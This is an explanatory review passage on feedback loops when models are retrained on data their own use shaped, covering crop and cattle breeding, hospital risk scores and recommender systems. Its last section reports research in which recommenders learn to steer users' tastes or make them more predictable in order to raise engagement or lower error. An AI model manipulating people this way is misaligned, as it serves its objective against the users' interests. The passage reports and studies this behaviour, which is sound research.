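Retraining slows the decline in accuracy but doesn't stop it. In *Evaluating Methods of Updating Training Data in Long-Term Genomewide Selection*, Neyhart, Tiede and colleagues (2017) simulated 15 cycles of barley breeding, adding 150 newly tested lines to the training data each time. Accuracy fell under every method of choosing these lines. They conclude that this happened mainly because genetic differences accounted for a shrinking share of the variation in the measurements, as in the calculation above. About 10 percent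 of the genes that affected the trait had only one variant left after the first cycle, and about 70 percent did by the fifteenth.

Data on rejected candidates, which can help a lender, were less useful here. Expanding the training data with only the lines predicted to perform worst gave the least accurate retrained models in the early cycles, while adding those predicted to perform best worked well. The best lines were mostly the parents of the next candidates, so they shared more genes with the plants the model had to predict. A mixture of the best and worst lines did about as well as the best alone. Without retraining, accuracy collapsed, but more genetic variation remained at the end because the breeder was no longer selecting effectively.

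Sabadin, DoVale and colleagues (2022), in *Optimizing self-pollinated crop breeding employing genomic selection*, reached a similar result for rice. Adding at least 768 new plants to the training data each cycle kept prediction accuracy satisfactory for 8 to 10 cycles. After 10 to 12 cycles, accuracy was very low even with updated training data. They attribute this mainly to a lack of genetic variability and suggest bringing in parents from outside the programme.

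### Holstein cattle

Dairy breeders once waited for a bull's daughters to produce milk before deciding whether to use him widely. Genomic selection lets them decide while the bull is still young, and frozen semen allows one popular bull to have many offspring. Many cows of the most common dairy breed, the Holstein, are therefore closely related.

Geneticists track the loss of genetic variation with the inbreeding coefficient, the probability that an animal's two copies of a gene come from the same ancestor. If it rises by 1 percent per generation, the population loses variation as fast as an ideal, randomly mating population of 50 animals. A common guideline is to keep this rate below 1 percent when estimating inbreeding from family trees. *Opportunities of Genomics for the Use of Semen Cryo-Conserved in Gene Banks* (Oldenbroek and Windig, 2022) cites a stricter limit of 0.5 percent for estimates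 from DNA, which pick up more of the effects of selection.

A study of 6,280 bulls from the Dutch-Flemish Holstein programme found that the rate of inbreeding dipped around 2000, when the programme began to limit the use of related parents and also changed its breeding goals. After genomic selection arrived around 2010, the rate rose sharply, to between 1.8 and 2.8 percent per generation depending on how it was measured. At 2.1 percent, a population would lose about 19 percent of its genetic variation in ten generations, compared with 5 percent at a rate of 0.5 percent.

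Italian Holsteins show a similar pattern. In *Genetic Diversity in the Italian Holstein Dairy Cattle*, Ablondi, Sabbioni and colleagues (2022) compared cows born in 2006–2010 with cows born in 2015–2019, after genomic selection had begun. Inbreeding, measured from DNA, rose by 0.32 percent a year in the earlier group and 0.70 percent a year in the later one. Much of the difference arose because the average generation had become much shorter. The increase per generation differed less, at 1.72 percent in the earlier group and 2.1 percent in the later one.

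These are before-and-after comparisons, so other changes in breeding may have contributed. Genomic selection also does not always have this effect. A French study that Oldenbroek and Windig describe found no significant change in inbreeding rates in the Montbéliarde and Normande breeds after genomic selection was introduced, but the rate rose in French Holsteins, where breeders had used one popular bull very heavily. Ablondi and colleagues found that the effective size of the Italian population, estimated from DNA, had recently increased, a result they call counterintuitive.

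### Choosing less related parents

Breeders can limit the loss with optimum contribution selection, which chooses the set of parents with the highest average merit whose average kinship stays below a chosen threshold. Kinship is the probability that copies of a gene drawn at random from two animals descend from the same ancestral copy. It is normally 0.5 for an animal compared with itself, 0.25 for full brothers and 0 for unrelated animals.

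Suppose a breeder wants two bulls to use equally. Bulls A and B are brothers with merits of 10 and 9. Bull C is unrelated to them and has a merit of 8. Choosing A and B gives an average merit of 9.5. Their average kinship, counting each bull with itself, is (0.5 + 0.5 + 0.25 + 0.25) / 4 = 0.375. Choosing A and C gives an average merit of 9 and an average kinship of 0.25. If average kinship can't exceed 0.3, the best pair allowed is A and C, which lowers merit by about 5 percent and kinship by a third compared with A and B.

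Gautason, Sahana and colleagues (2023), in *Impact of kinship matrices on genetic gain and inbreeding*, measured a similar trade-off in a simulated herd modelled on Icelandic dairy cattle. They selected 40 bulls in each of 15 generations and compared ways of calculating kinship. When they calculated kinship from DNA, the herd made 96 percent of the genetic gain it made with family trees, and average kinship rose 67 percent as fast. Both versions used optimum contribution selection, so these figures do not show what the herd would have gained without it. Several earlier studies had found that family trees gave the better trade-off, possibly because those studies let the number of bulls vary.

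In the better version, kinship rose by 0.5 percent per generation, but genetic variance in the selected trait still fell by about 2.5 percent, probably because selection changed the frequencies of the genes behind the trait. Inbreeding rates alone may therefore understate how quickly a programme uses up the variation it is selecting on.

The method also requires someone to control the choice of parents. A committee of farmers and specialists makes the main selection decisions for Icelandic cattle. In Italy, breeders decide for their own herds, and a farmer who avoids a popular bull bears the whole cost while every herd shares the benefit.

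### Gene banks

Frozen semen, embryos and stored seeds give breeders a source of variation that later selection cannot change. According to Oldenbroek and Windig, the US livestock gene bank has over a million samples from more than 55,000 animals. Breeders and researchers have used material from over 6,000 of those animals.

Two bulls born in the 1950s are the direct male-line ancestors of more than 99 percent of known US Holstein bulls used for artificial insemination, so almost all of these bulls have one of two Y chromosomes. Researchers restored two lost male lines by using stored semen to fertilize eggs from elite modern cows. In only one generation, the seven resulting bulls matched the breed's average predicted economic merit, partly because half of each bull's genes came from a modern mother.

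Older stock falls further behind as breeding continues, and its value also depends on what breeders want. Oldenbroek and Windig cite an analysis in which older bulls added relatively little under the current breeding goal but more when the goal shifted towards udder health or fertility. Collections can also be incomplete. Measured against what it would take to rebuild each breed, the US collection is up to 98 percent complete for large populations but only 45 percent for rare breeds.

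### Gains have continued

Despite these losses, breeders have kept making progress. Ablondi and colleagues cite a study of US Holsteins in which genomic selection raised the yearly rate of genetic gain by 50 to 100 percent for yield traits and by 200 to 300 percent for fitness traits. The three French breeds also improved faster after breeders adopted it. In the corn experiment, yields rose in every cycle even though the breeders never retrained the model.

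Faster breeding can more than make up for smaller gains per cycle. In the rice simulation, the best scheme combined genomic selection with a later round of field measurement and took two years per cycle instead of four. After ten years, its gain was 166 percent higher than that of traditional selection, although genetic variation had declined faster.

Genetic improvement has stopped completely only in simulations, and those by Jannink and by Neyhart and colleagues exclude both new mutations and parents from outside the breeding population. Cattle have continued to improve, but over too few generations to contradict these results. Among Italian Holsteins, the parents of breeding bulls now average about 2.4 years old when their sons are born. At that pace, the 12 cycles after which Jannink's simulated barley stopped improving would take nearly 30 years.

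## Hospital risk models that prevent what they predict

When clinicians act on a risk model's warnings, the hospital loses evidence of how ill some patients would otherwise have become. The patients themselves remain as varied as before, whereas a breeder's choices can remove gene variants from a herd.

### A prediction that changes its outcome

Suppose that 40 percent of a certain type of patient develop a complication if nobody intervenes. Clinicians give more care to patients with higher predicted risks, and this care lowers the actual risk by half the predicted risk. If the model predicts p, the actual risk is

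0.4 − 0.5p.

The hospital trains its first model on records from before deployment, so the model predicts a risk of 0.4. Clinicians respond, and the risk falls to 0.2. Developers retrain on the new records, and the second model predicts 0.2. Clinicians now do less, so the risk rises to 0.3. The next predictions are 0.3, 0.25 and 0.275, and they settle at about 0.267, where the prediction matches the resulting risk (0.4 − 0.5 × 0.267 ≈ 0.267).

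The final prediction is accurate, since about 27 percent of these patients do develop the complication. But only 20 percent did when clinicians acted on the first model, which had predicted twice that rate.

The latest records also no longer show the untreated risk. They would look the same whether that risk was 0.267 and clinicians ignored the model, or it was 0.533 and care lowered it by the full predicted amount. An administrator who took 0.267 for the untreated risk might conclude that these patients don't need the extra care. Collecting more data under the same policy doesn't help distinguish the two cases, and the same problem arises with a controller that always follows one feedback rule.

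Treatment also makes different patients look more alike in the records. If a second type of patient has an untreated risk of 0.1 and clinicians respond in the same way, the prediction for that type settles at 0.067. The two types differ in risk by 0.3 without treatment, but by only 0.2 in the records.

### Stable and optimal models

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) presents a general theory of such loops. A model has parameters θ, and deploying it produces data with distribution D(θ), where the function D is called the distribution map. In the hospital example, θ is the prediction p, and D(p) is a population in which a share 0.4 − 0.5p of patients develop the complication. Ordinary machine-learning theory assumes that D(θ) is the same for every model.

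The performative risk of a model is its average error on the data that its own deployment produces:

PR(θ) = E[ℓ(z; θ)], with z drawn from D(θ).

Here z is a single case and ℓ is the loss, which measures the model's error on that case. "Risk" in this sense means prediction error, not danger to patients.

A model is a stable point if no other model has a lower average loss on the data that its deployment produces. Retraining on that data then returns the same model. The optimal point is the model with the lowest performative risk, which is a model's average loss on the data that its own deployment would produce.

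The two points usually differ. If the loss is the squared difference between the prediction and the outcome (1 for a complication, 0 for none), the performative risk in the hospital example is 0.4 − 1.3p + 2p². It is about 0.196 at the stable prediction of 0.267 and reaches its minimum of about 0.189 at a prediction of 0.325. The optimal model therefore overstates the risk of a complication, which is actually about 0.24 at that prediction. Its average error is still lower because the higher prediction prompts more care, which makes complications rarer and outcomes easier to predict. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in a survey also titled *Performative Prediction*, call reducing error by changing outcomes steering, as opposed to learning, which improves a model's fit to the existing data.

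Steering can also harm patients. Suppose clinicians give up on patients with high predicted risks, so that a predicted risk of p leads to an actual risk of 0.4 + 0.5p. Repeated retraining then produces predictions of 0.4, 0.6, 0.7 and so on, approaching 0.8, a self-fulfilling prophecy that doubles the original risk. The optimal point, a prediction of 1, is even worse for patients because 90 percent of them develop the complication, while the model is wrong about only 10 percent.

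### When retraining converges

Perdomo and colleagues prove that repeated retraining converges to a single stable point if

ε < γ/β.

If the model's parameters change by an amount s, the data distribution moves by at most εs, where ε is the sensitivity. This movement is measured as the average distance cases would have to shift to turn the old distribution into the new one. The minimum curvature of the loss is γ, which must be above zero, and β limits how quickly the slope of the loss changes when the model or the data change. Each round of retraining then multiplies the model's distance from the stable point by at most εβ/γ.

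In the first hospital example, ε is 0.5. With squared error, γ and β are both 2, so γ/β is 1 and the condition holds. The prediction starts 0.133 from the stable point, and the distance halves each round. If care lowered the risk by 1.5 times the prediction, down to a minimum of zero, ε would be 1.5 and the predictions would alternate forever between 0.4 and 0. Perdomo and colleagues show that retraining can also fail to converge if the loss lacks the required curvature or smoothness.

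Convergence does not guarantee a good model, even when the only aim is accurate prediction. Another theorem limits the distance between stable and optimal points to 2Lε/γ, where L is the fastest rate at which the loss can change with the data. If clinicians respond only weakly to the predictions, the two points must be close together. In the hospital example L is 2, so the limit is 1, which is no help because two probabilities can never differ by more than 1.

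### Treatment thresholds

Clinicians often treat patients whose predicted risk exceeds a cutoff. Suppose the cutoff is 0.3, and treatment lowers each patient's risk from 0.4 to 0.1. The first model predicts 0.4, so clinicians treat everyone, and 100 out of every 1,000 patients fall ill. A model retrained on those outcomes predicts 0.1, so clinicians treat nobody, and 400 fall ill. The next model predicts 0.4 again, and the cycle repeats. On average, 250 patients per 1,000 fall ill, compared with 100 if the hospital had kept its first model.

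This example has no stable prediction, because any prediction above 0.3 leads to an actual risk of 0.1 and any other prediction leads to a risk of 0.4. Economists had studied this kind of problem decades earlier. As Hardt and Mendler-Dünner recount, Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that statistics and economic theory could not make economic forecasting possible, since an influential forecast would change the economy. In 1954 Grunberg and Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, answered that a public forecast can come true if the outcome depends continuously on it. On a square graph of outcomes against forecasts, an unbroken line from the left edge to the right must cross the diagonal, where the two are equal. In the hospital example, the treatment cutoff creates a break in the line, which lets it skip the diagonal.

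The cutoff also violates the condition for convergence, because moving a prediction from just below 0.3 to just above it changes the outcome a lot. Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments*, consider this a serious limitation of the early theory, since people act on cutoffs in medicine, education and elsewhere. They study a weaker kind of stability, in which an institution switches at random between several models and no single model would have had a lower average loss than the mixture on the resulting data. For a broad class of loss functions, some mixture comes as close to this stability as desired, however predictions affect people. Their algorithm needs far fewer deployments than earlier methods to find one.

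For the hospital with the cutoff, an approximately stable mixture would predict a risk slightly above 0.3 a third of the time and slightly below 0.3 otherwise. The average risk would be 0.3, in line with the predictions. But 300 patients per 1,000 would fall ill, even more than in the cycle, so the hospital would be better off keeping its unstable first model.

### Replacing a score that clinicians already use

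*Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias* (Liley, Emerson and colleagues, 2020) examines what happens when medical risk scores are replaced. In one example, a score correctly links a drug to emergency hospital admissions, and doctors take patients off the drug. Developers then fit a new score to the patients' original prescriptions and their later outcomes. Many of the patients originally prescribed the drug had stopped taking it, so the new score underestimates the drug's danger.

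The analysis assumes that developers keep updating the score this way, that higher scores prompt larger interventions, and that these interventions reduce risk. Even if every new score fits its data perfectly, the scores either converge to one that predicts the risk remaining after the interventions it prompts or eventually alternate between two values. Neither result generally prevents as many bad outcomes as possible with a limited budget for care.

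A more accurate model can also look worse after deployment. In the first hospital example, the correct prediction of 0.4 leads to a risk of 0.2, an error of 0.2. A poor model that predicts 0.3 leads to a risk of 0.25, an error of 0.05. Liley, Emerson and colleagues warn that this kind of comparison could lead an organization to reject a better score.

Developers can avoid some of these problems by keeping data from earlier rounds. The first hospital model predicted a risk of 0.4 and the actual risk was 0.2, while the second predicted 0.2 and the actual risk was 0.3. A straight line through these two points reaches 0.4 at a prediction of zero, which is the untreated risk. The two models' different predictions provide the variation that the latest records lack. The calculation is valid only if nothing else changed between the rounds, and developers often can't tell whether an old model is wrong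 because of its own influence or because the patients have changed. They can also leave some patients without a score, but those patients lose any benefit from it.

A third approach keeps the old score and adds a new one. Clinicians act on the old score, then act again on the new one, which measures the remaining risk. In a simplified model, these interventions can build up until everyone has almost the same risk, though the cost could be very high. Under some assumptions, the scores fluctuate chaotically instead.

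### Simulated retraining in intensive care

In 2023, Akhil Vaid and colleagues estimated the size of the problem by simulating the use of risk models with data from 130,000 critical-care admissions at two health systems, Mount Sinai in New York and Beth Israel Deaconess in Boston (Mount Sinai, *What Is the Impact of Predictive AI in the Health Care Setting?*). The models predicted death or acute kidney injury within five days of admission to intensive care.

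ACP Internist's *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time* (2023) gives the results for three scenarios:

| Scenario | Result |
|---|---|
| Hospital uses a mortality model, then retrains it once | Model loses 9–39% of its specificity |
| Hospital uses a kidney-injury model, then builds a mortality model | Mortality model loses 8–15% of its specificity |
| Hospital uses both models at once | Each lowers the other's effective accuracy by 1–28% |

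Sensitivity is the share of patients with the outcome whom the model flags, and specificity is the share of patients without the outcome whom it leaves unflagged. According to HealthDay, the researchers held sensitivity at 90 percent when they measured the losses in the first scenario. A model with 80 percent specificity would raise 200 false alarms per 1,000 patients who survive. Losing a quarter of that specificity would lower it to 60 percent and double the false alarms to 400.

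The second scenario shows that a model can damage data for a different task. Preventing kidney injury also prevents some deaths, so the records understate how dangerous the early signs of kidney trouble are. Keeping each model's training data separate would not avoid this, because the models share the same patients. Vaid recommends that hospitals track which patients' care a prediction has influenced.

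The admissions in this study were real, but the researchers simulated how clinicians responded to the models, and the losses depend on those simulated responses. Most of the other evidence is further from hospital practice. The work of Perdomo and colleagues and of Liley, Emerson and colleagues consists mainly of proofs and constructed examples. Few studies evaluate medical AI after deployment. In the review *Real-World Implementation and Evaluation of AI-Driven Clinical Decision Support in Emergency Medicine*, only two of 20 studies did so, one of them by interviewing 16 clinicians about usability and workflow. The theoretical evidence that retraining can damage a hospital model is strong, but how often this happens and how much it harms patients remain uncertain.

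### Accurate models that cause harm

Hospitals usually judge a risk model by how well it predicts, which can make a harmful model look good or a helpful one look bad. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical medical centre that wants to give radiotherapy to fewer patients with end-stage cancer. The centre uses a model to select for treatment the patients likely to survive longest, who tend to have slow-growing tumours. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the centre withdraws treatment from the patients who would have benefited.

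The model's accuracy can improve as a result. Accuracy is often measured by the AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random patient who has the outcome above a random patient who doesn't, with ties counting as half. Suppose the centre has 100 patients with slow-growing tumours and 100 with fast-growing ones. Six-month survival is 60 percent for slow-growing tumours with or without treatment, and for fast-growing tumours it is 40 percent with treatment and 20 percent without. If the centre treats everyone, the AUC is 0.60. If it stops treating the fast-growing tumours, 20 more patients die within six months and the AUC rises to 0.71, because survival now differs more between the two groups.

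*Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* describes a similar hypothetical case in which the model is also retrained. A hospital offers ECMO, a machine that oxygenates blood outside the body, only to patients with a predicted chance of survival of at least 10 percent. The model predicts 9 percent for a patient with severe lung failure who has had a stem-cell transplant, so the patient doesn't receive ECMO and dies. After more such deaths, the retrained model predicts 0 percent for these patients. Even if ECMO improves enough to save them, the hospital's data will not show the improvement, because none of them receive ECMO.

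The opposite can happen when clinicians treat high-risk patients successfully. If a model correctly gives 100 patients an untreated risk of 0.4 and another 100 a risk of 0.1, its AUC is 0.70 before anyone acts on its predictions. If treatment then halves the risk in the first group, the number of complications falls from 50 to 30 and the AUC falls to 0.60. If treatment lowers that group's risk to 0.1, there are 20 complications, but the AUC is 0.5, no better than guessing. A hospital that looked only at the AUC might switch off a model that was helping to prevent 30 complications.

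A fall in accuracy can therefore be a sign of success. Van Amsterdam and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about calibration. A model is well calibrated if its predicted risks match how often the outcome occurs, so that about 20 percent of patients with a predicted risk of 20 percent have the outcome. They prove that a model that is well calibrated both before and after deployment has either left treatment unchanged or changed it only for patients on whom the treatment has no effect. Their proofs cover a simple setting with one yes-or-no patient characteristic, in which doctors previously treated everyone or no one. They used no patient data, but in their numerical experiments harmful models appeared without extreme treatment effects, and the AUC sometimes rose by more than 0.1.

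Accuracy can also fall for ordinary reasons. ACP Internist notes that sepsis alerts changed during the first wave of COVID-19, and one hospital temporarily disabled them. To tell success from failure, a hospital has to look at treatments and patients' health as well as predictions. The intensive-care review suggests recording how often clinicians follow a model's recommendations, since falling accuracy is more likely to reflect success if they usually follow them. A stronger test is to randomly assign some clinicians to use the model and compare their patients' outcomes with those of other clinicians' patients.

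Retraining can do harm even when a model's accuracy has fallen because the model prevented complications. The model can keep preventing them despite a low AUC if the hospital leaves it unchanged, but it can become harmful if developers try to restore its accuracy by fitting it to the outcomes of treated patients.

Developers could instead build a model that predicts what would happen to a patient with a given treatment or with none. The intensive-care review calls this approach preferable but says it ideally requires randomized trial data. With ordinary records, developers must assume that they have measured everything that affected both the choice of treatment and the outcome. They also need similar patients who received different treatments, and such patients are harder to find when clinicians widely follow a risk model.

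### Scotland's emergency-admission score

Scotland's health service has had to deal with the influence of an existing score nationwide. Since 2006 it has used SPARRA (Scottish Patients At Risk of Re-admission and Admission) to predict who will need emergency hospital care within a year. Public Health Scotland calculates scores every month for almost the whole population, and general practitioners can use them to plan care. Version 3 came into use in 2012–13.

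*Development and assessment of a machine learning tool for predicting emergency admission* (Liley, Bohner and colleagues, 2024) describes version 4 of the tool, which was trained on the records of about 4.8 million people from 2013 to 2018. Version 4 was more accurate than version 3. The 50,000 people it scored highest included about 4,000 more who went on to have an emergency admission than version 3's top 50,000. But GPs could already see version 3 scores during those years. If they gave extra care to patients with a particular risk factor, version 4 could have learned to underestimate the danger of that factor.

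The researchers proposed giving GPs whichever of the two scores was higher. In the first hospital example, version 3 would predict 0.4 and version 4, trained on the results of the GPs' response, would predict 0.2. A GP who saw only the new score would do less, and the risk would rise to 0.3. With the higher score, the GP would continue the extra care and the risk would stay at 0.2. Using the higher score was slightly less accurate. It also preserves any overestimates in the old score, for instance for a disease that has become easier to treat since 2012.

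Frequent retraining may also be unnecessary. The researchers trained a model on data up to May 2014, tested it at five dates from 2015 to 2017, and found no significant decline in performance. Scores still became outdated if nobody recalculated them as patients aged or fell ill. Public Health Scotland had used version 3 for a decade without changing the model, calculating new scores every month, and planned to do the same with version 4.

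The size of version 3's effect on the data is unknown. The score was available throughout Scotland, so Liley, Bohner and colleagues could not compare patients there with similar patients whose GPs had no access to it.

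## Recommender systems retrained on the choices they shaped

A recommender system gets no follow-up data on the items it leaves out, whereas a hospital can find out what happened to each of its patients, including those its risk model didn't flag. People mostly choose from what a service shows them, so a song that is never recommended gets few plays. When developers retrain the model, the data contains little evidence that anyone would enjoy the song. Researchers call this distortion exposure bias.

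Suppose listeners like two songs equally and play each song half the time they see it. A service shows song A 600 times and song B 400 times, so A gets 300 plays and B gets 200. A model trained on play counts will rate A higher, although the songs differ only in exposure. If the service then divides exposure in proportion to plays, A keeps its 60 percent share and the mistake persists. If the service favours popular songs more strongly, for instance in proportion to the square of their plays, A's share grows to 69 percent, then 84, then 96.

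Developers can correct the error by dividing plays by showings, which gives one half for both songs. They need a record of which songs the service showed and where in the list, since people click less on items further down. The correction doesn't work for a song the service never showed, because there are no showings to divide by.

### Simulated shoppers and listeners

*How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility* (Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt, 2017) simulated 100 users to compare recommenders trained once with recommenders retrained every round. Ten new items arrived each round, and each user chose one item based on how much they expected to enjoy it and its place in the list. An item in tenth place had about 16 percent of the weight it would have had in first place.

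The study measured how alike two users were with the Jaccard index, the number of items both have consumed divided by the number that at least one has consumed. It compared ordinary recommenders with an ideal one that knew what each user would enjoy. After a single round of training, users with similar tastes became slightly more alike than under the ideal recommender, but the difference soon disappeared. With constant retraining, all four ordinary recommenders made users more alike than the ideal one did, and the effect grew without a matching gain in enjoyment. The users who enjoyed their items least had generally become most like their nearest neighbours.

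The simulated users' tastes never changed, so their behaviour converged only because of what they saw. They also knew roughly 98 percent of an item's value to them in advance, which left the recommenders little room to be useful. In a preliminary test, weighting the data to correct for the recommender's influence raised users' enjoyment and reduced the convergence.

Barlacchi and colleagues used real purchase and listening histories as the starting point for their 2026 simulation of monthly retraining. After they removed people with too few active months, the Amazon data covered 1,021 shoppers and 1,448 kinds of product, and the Last.fm data covered 366 listeners and 9,254 artists. They trained and tested each recommender on six months of data, then simulated the same people's choices for 24 months. Each simulated person made as many choices on a given day as the real person had.

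For each choice, the simulated person took one of the recommender's top 20 items with a fixed probability, called the adoption rate. Otherwise they picked from a separate list of 40 percent generally popular items, 40 percent personal favourites and 20 percent random items they had never tried. The researchers tested eight recommenders, from ItemKNN, a simple method that suggests items similar to those a person already consumes, to neural networks that also use information about the people and products. They ran each recommender five times on each of two datasets at each of five adoption rates from 0 to 100 percent, for a total of 400 simulations.

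### The diversity paradox

The results after two years seem to support the diversity paradox, in which each person's choices become more varied while the population's choices become less varied. On Last.fm, the individual Gini coefficient was much lower at high adoption rates for all eight recommenders, meaning that people spread their plays more evenly. On Amazon, the differences were small. An earlier version of the study, *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops* (Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues, 2025), used only Amazon data and concluded that the feedback loop increases individual variety.

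The 2026 version also tracks individual variety over time at each adoption rate, and variety falls in every model. For example, suppose the average individual Gini rises from 0.3 to 0.5 when nobody takes the recommendations and from 0.2 to 0.4 when everybody does. Comparing only the final month, 0.4 against 0.5, would suggest that the recommender made choices more varied, even though variety declined in both cases. Barlacchi and colleagues therefore call the apparent gain illusory.

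That may be too strong. The simulations with zero adoption act as a control group, and comparing the others with them is the usual way to isolate the recommender's effect. In the example, the recommender did leave people with more varied choices than they would otherwise have had. But the comparison depends on how accurately the simulations model the choices people make without recommendations.

The decline over time may also come partly from the measure, which covers a person's whole history and can rise even if habits stay the same. Suppose that each month a listener plays the same favourite artist three times and a different new artist once. The Gini is 0.25 after one month, 0.42 after two and 0.67 after a year.

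The evidence that recommenders concentrate demand across the population is stronger, because it comes from comparing adoption rates. The effect depends heavily on the recommender and the data, though. SpectralCF, which looks for patterns across the whole network of shoppers and products, raised the collective Gini on Amazon from 0.71 to 0.95 at full adoption. Two other models, BPR and DCN-V2, also raised it sharply. Under all three, the average similarity between shoppers more than doubled. With SpectralCF, for example, coffee sold 36 percent more at 80 percent adoption than at 20 percent, while electrical outlets sold 86 percent less.

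In the initial accuracy tests, these three models recommended only about 2, 7 and 4 percent of Amazon products respectively, compared with 39 to 71 percent for the other five models. On Last.fm, SpectralCF covered 57 percent of artists and left the distribution of listeners across artists almost unchanged. Low coverage before deployment may therefore be a useful warning sign, although eight models are too few to establish a rule.

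The Last.fm data changed little overall. Similarity between listeners rose by at most 15 percent between no and full adoption, and under ItemKNN it fell slightly as niche artists gained new listeners. Popular artists gained plays mainly because their existing listeners returned more often. Individual listening became more even under SpectralCF, which lowered the individual Gini, but people were redistributing plays among artists they already knew rather than discovering new music.

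### Evidence from real services

Simulations can cover years of retraining, but their users follow rules that the researchers wrote. In *Algorithmic Effects on the Diversity of Consumption on Spotify* (2020), Anderson, Maystre and colleagues instead analysed about 70 billion plays by more than 100 million Spotify users over four weeks in July 2019. They placed songs in a mathematical space where songs that often appear on the same playlists are close together, then measured how widely each person's listening was spread. Unlike entropy or the Gini coefficient, this measure accounts for how similar the songs are.

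On Spotify, music that people found for themselves was typically much more varied than music from algorithms and curated playlists. People whose listening became more varied over time tended to move away from recommendations. Among people who played similar numbers of songs, those with varied listening were up to 25 percentage points less likely to leave the service. None of this shows that recommendations narrow people's listening, since people may turn to recommendations when they already want more of the same, such as background music for work.

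*The Engagement-Diversity Connection* (Holtz, Carterette and colleagues, 2020) reports a randomized experiment on 852,937 Spotify subscribers in 17 countries who had never played a podcast on the service. For two weeks in 2019, everyone's home screen included a shelf of ten suggested podcasts. One group saw podcasts that a neural network had chosen based on their music listening and demographic details. The other saw the most popular podcasts among people of the same age group, gender and country.

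Holtz and colleagues found that personalized suggestions increased podcast plays by 29 percent. Among people who played at least one podcast, individual listening was less varied in the personalized group, with the entropy of categories 11.5 percent lower. Differences between people rose by 6 percent. The entropy comparison could mislead, because personalization attracted listeners who would otherwise have played nothing. But the researchers also estimated the effect on people who would have listened either way and again found less variety.

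These results are the reverse of the diversity paradox. Holtz and colleagues contrast them with a 2019 retail experiment by Lee and Hosanagar, in which a recommender maintained or increased individual variety but reduced variety across all customers. They also cite a news experiment by Claussen, Peukert and Sen in which personalization narrowed what each person read.

The experiments conflict partly because they made different comparisons. Spotify's control group also received recommendations, but everyone of the same age group, gender and country got the same ones, so personalized lists made people less alike than the shared lists did. Lee and Hosanagar tested the effect of adding a recommender where there had been none. The measures also differ. Research on sales usually counts individual products, whereas Holtz and colleagues counted podcast categories. A listener who replaces one news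 podcast and one comedy podcast with four true-crime podcasts hears more shows from fewer categories.

*Streaming Services and the Homogenization of Music Consumption* (2020) notes that people who adopt Spotify listen to a larger set of music, which makes them overlap more by chance. If two people each play 10 songs chosen at random from a catalogue of 100, they share one on average, and their Jaccard index is about 0.05. If each plays 50, they share 25 on average, and the index is about 0.33. After adjusting for this effect, the study finds that adopting Spotify made people's listening less similar, and increasingly so over time. Barlacchi and colleagues used the plain Jaccard index, so larger purchase histories could explain some of the growing similarity between their simulated Amazon shoppers.

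People who join a streaming service get search, playlists and a huge catalogue as well as recommendations, so the study can't isolate the recommender's effect either. *Follow the guides* finds that recommendations from algorithms and from human editors can have opposite effects on variety, depending on the type of listener.

The Spotify podcast experiment also kept its recommendations fixed for the full two weeks, so it tests how recommendations affect people but not what happens when developers retrain the system on the resulting choices.

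### Making users more predictable

Besides influencing people through what they see, a recommender might also change what they want. The computer scientist Stuart Russell has argued that systems designed to maximize engagement can increase it by making users more predictable. If so, removing variation in the behavior that generates the system's data would directly serve its objective.

A common model of choice shows why. Suppose a user picks between a video worth 1 to them and a video worth 0. The model gives the probability that they pick the better one as

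e^β / (e^β + 1),

where β measures how consistently the user follows their preferences. With β = 1 the probability is 73 percent, and with β = 4 it is 98 percent. A service that knows both users' tastes will get more engagement from the second user, so it has a reason to turn the first kind of user into the second.

*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll et al., 2022) simulates users who gradually adopt tastes that suit what they expect to see. Users with some tastes choose more consistently than others. The paper compares a myopic recommender, which maximizes immediate engagement, with one that uses reinforcement learning to maximize engagement over time. The long-term recommender drove most users' tastes into one small region, and the myopic one did the same to a lesser degree. Under random recommendations, tastes stayed more spread out and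 drifted in the opposite direction.

The long-term recommender scored higher on engagement, with 7.49 compared with 5.71 for the myopic system. But when the researchers judged the same choices by users' original tastes, the long-term recommender scored −0.08 and the myopic one 1.99. They then trained another long-term recommender to serve three sets of tastes: the users' current ones, their original ones, and those they would have developed under random recommendations. It scored 6.21 by original tastes, but its engagement score was 5.28, about 30 percent lower than the first long-term recommender's.

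Making a recommender myopic may not permanently remove its incentive to influence its future data. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) demonstrates this with a prediction test. A model must predict two random numbers that each average zero, so the best guess for both is zero. But if it guesses more than 0.5 for the second number, the first stops varying in the next round and becomes easy to predict. A guess just above 0.5 adds about 0.25 to the average squared error now but reduces the error later.

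Ordinary training almost never produced this behaviour, but it often appeared when the researchers added population-based training. This method runs many copies of a model, periodically replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth, and varies settings such as the learning rate. Each copy still learned only from its immediate errors, but the selection process favoured copies whose past guesses had made the numbers easier to predict. A company that tests several versions of a recommender for weeks and keeps the one with the best results could unintentionally create a similar pressure.

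Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news recommender. They designed the simulation so that seeing an article raised users' interest in its topic, and users who disliked their recommendations visited less often. Population-based training made the recommender accurate sooner, but it changed users' interests more and changed the mix of users faster. After a few hundred steps, usually only one type of user remained. At accuracies below 60 percent, however, population-based training caused less change than ordinary training.

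Moving the copies between separate environments, so that none benefited from its own earlier influence, largely solved the problem in the prediction test but did not work well in the news simulation.

Both papers show that a recommender could gain from changing its users' tastes if those tastes respond as the simulations assume. They don't show that this happens on real services. Carroll and colleagues wrote in 2022 that nobody had yet measured how much harmful or manipulative influence on preferences occurs in practice. More similar behaviour among users is weak evidence of such influence, since users in Chaney and colleagues' simulation behaved more alike even though their tastes were fixed.

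What people choose when they cannot see the recommendations would be better evidence. In the Spotify experiment, personalized suggestions on the home screen also increased podcast plays from other parts of the app by 10 percent and lowered the entropy of those plays by 3 percent. In the news experiment that Holtz and colleagues cite, personalization likewise narrowed what people read in sections that were not personalized. Holtz and colleagues suggest that recommendations may affect preferences.

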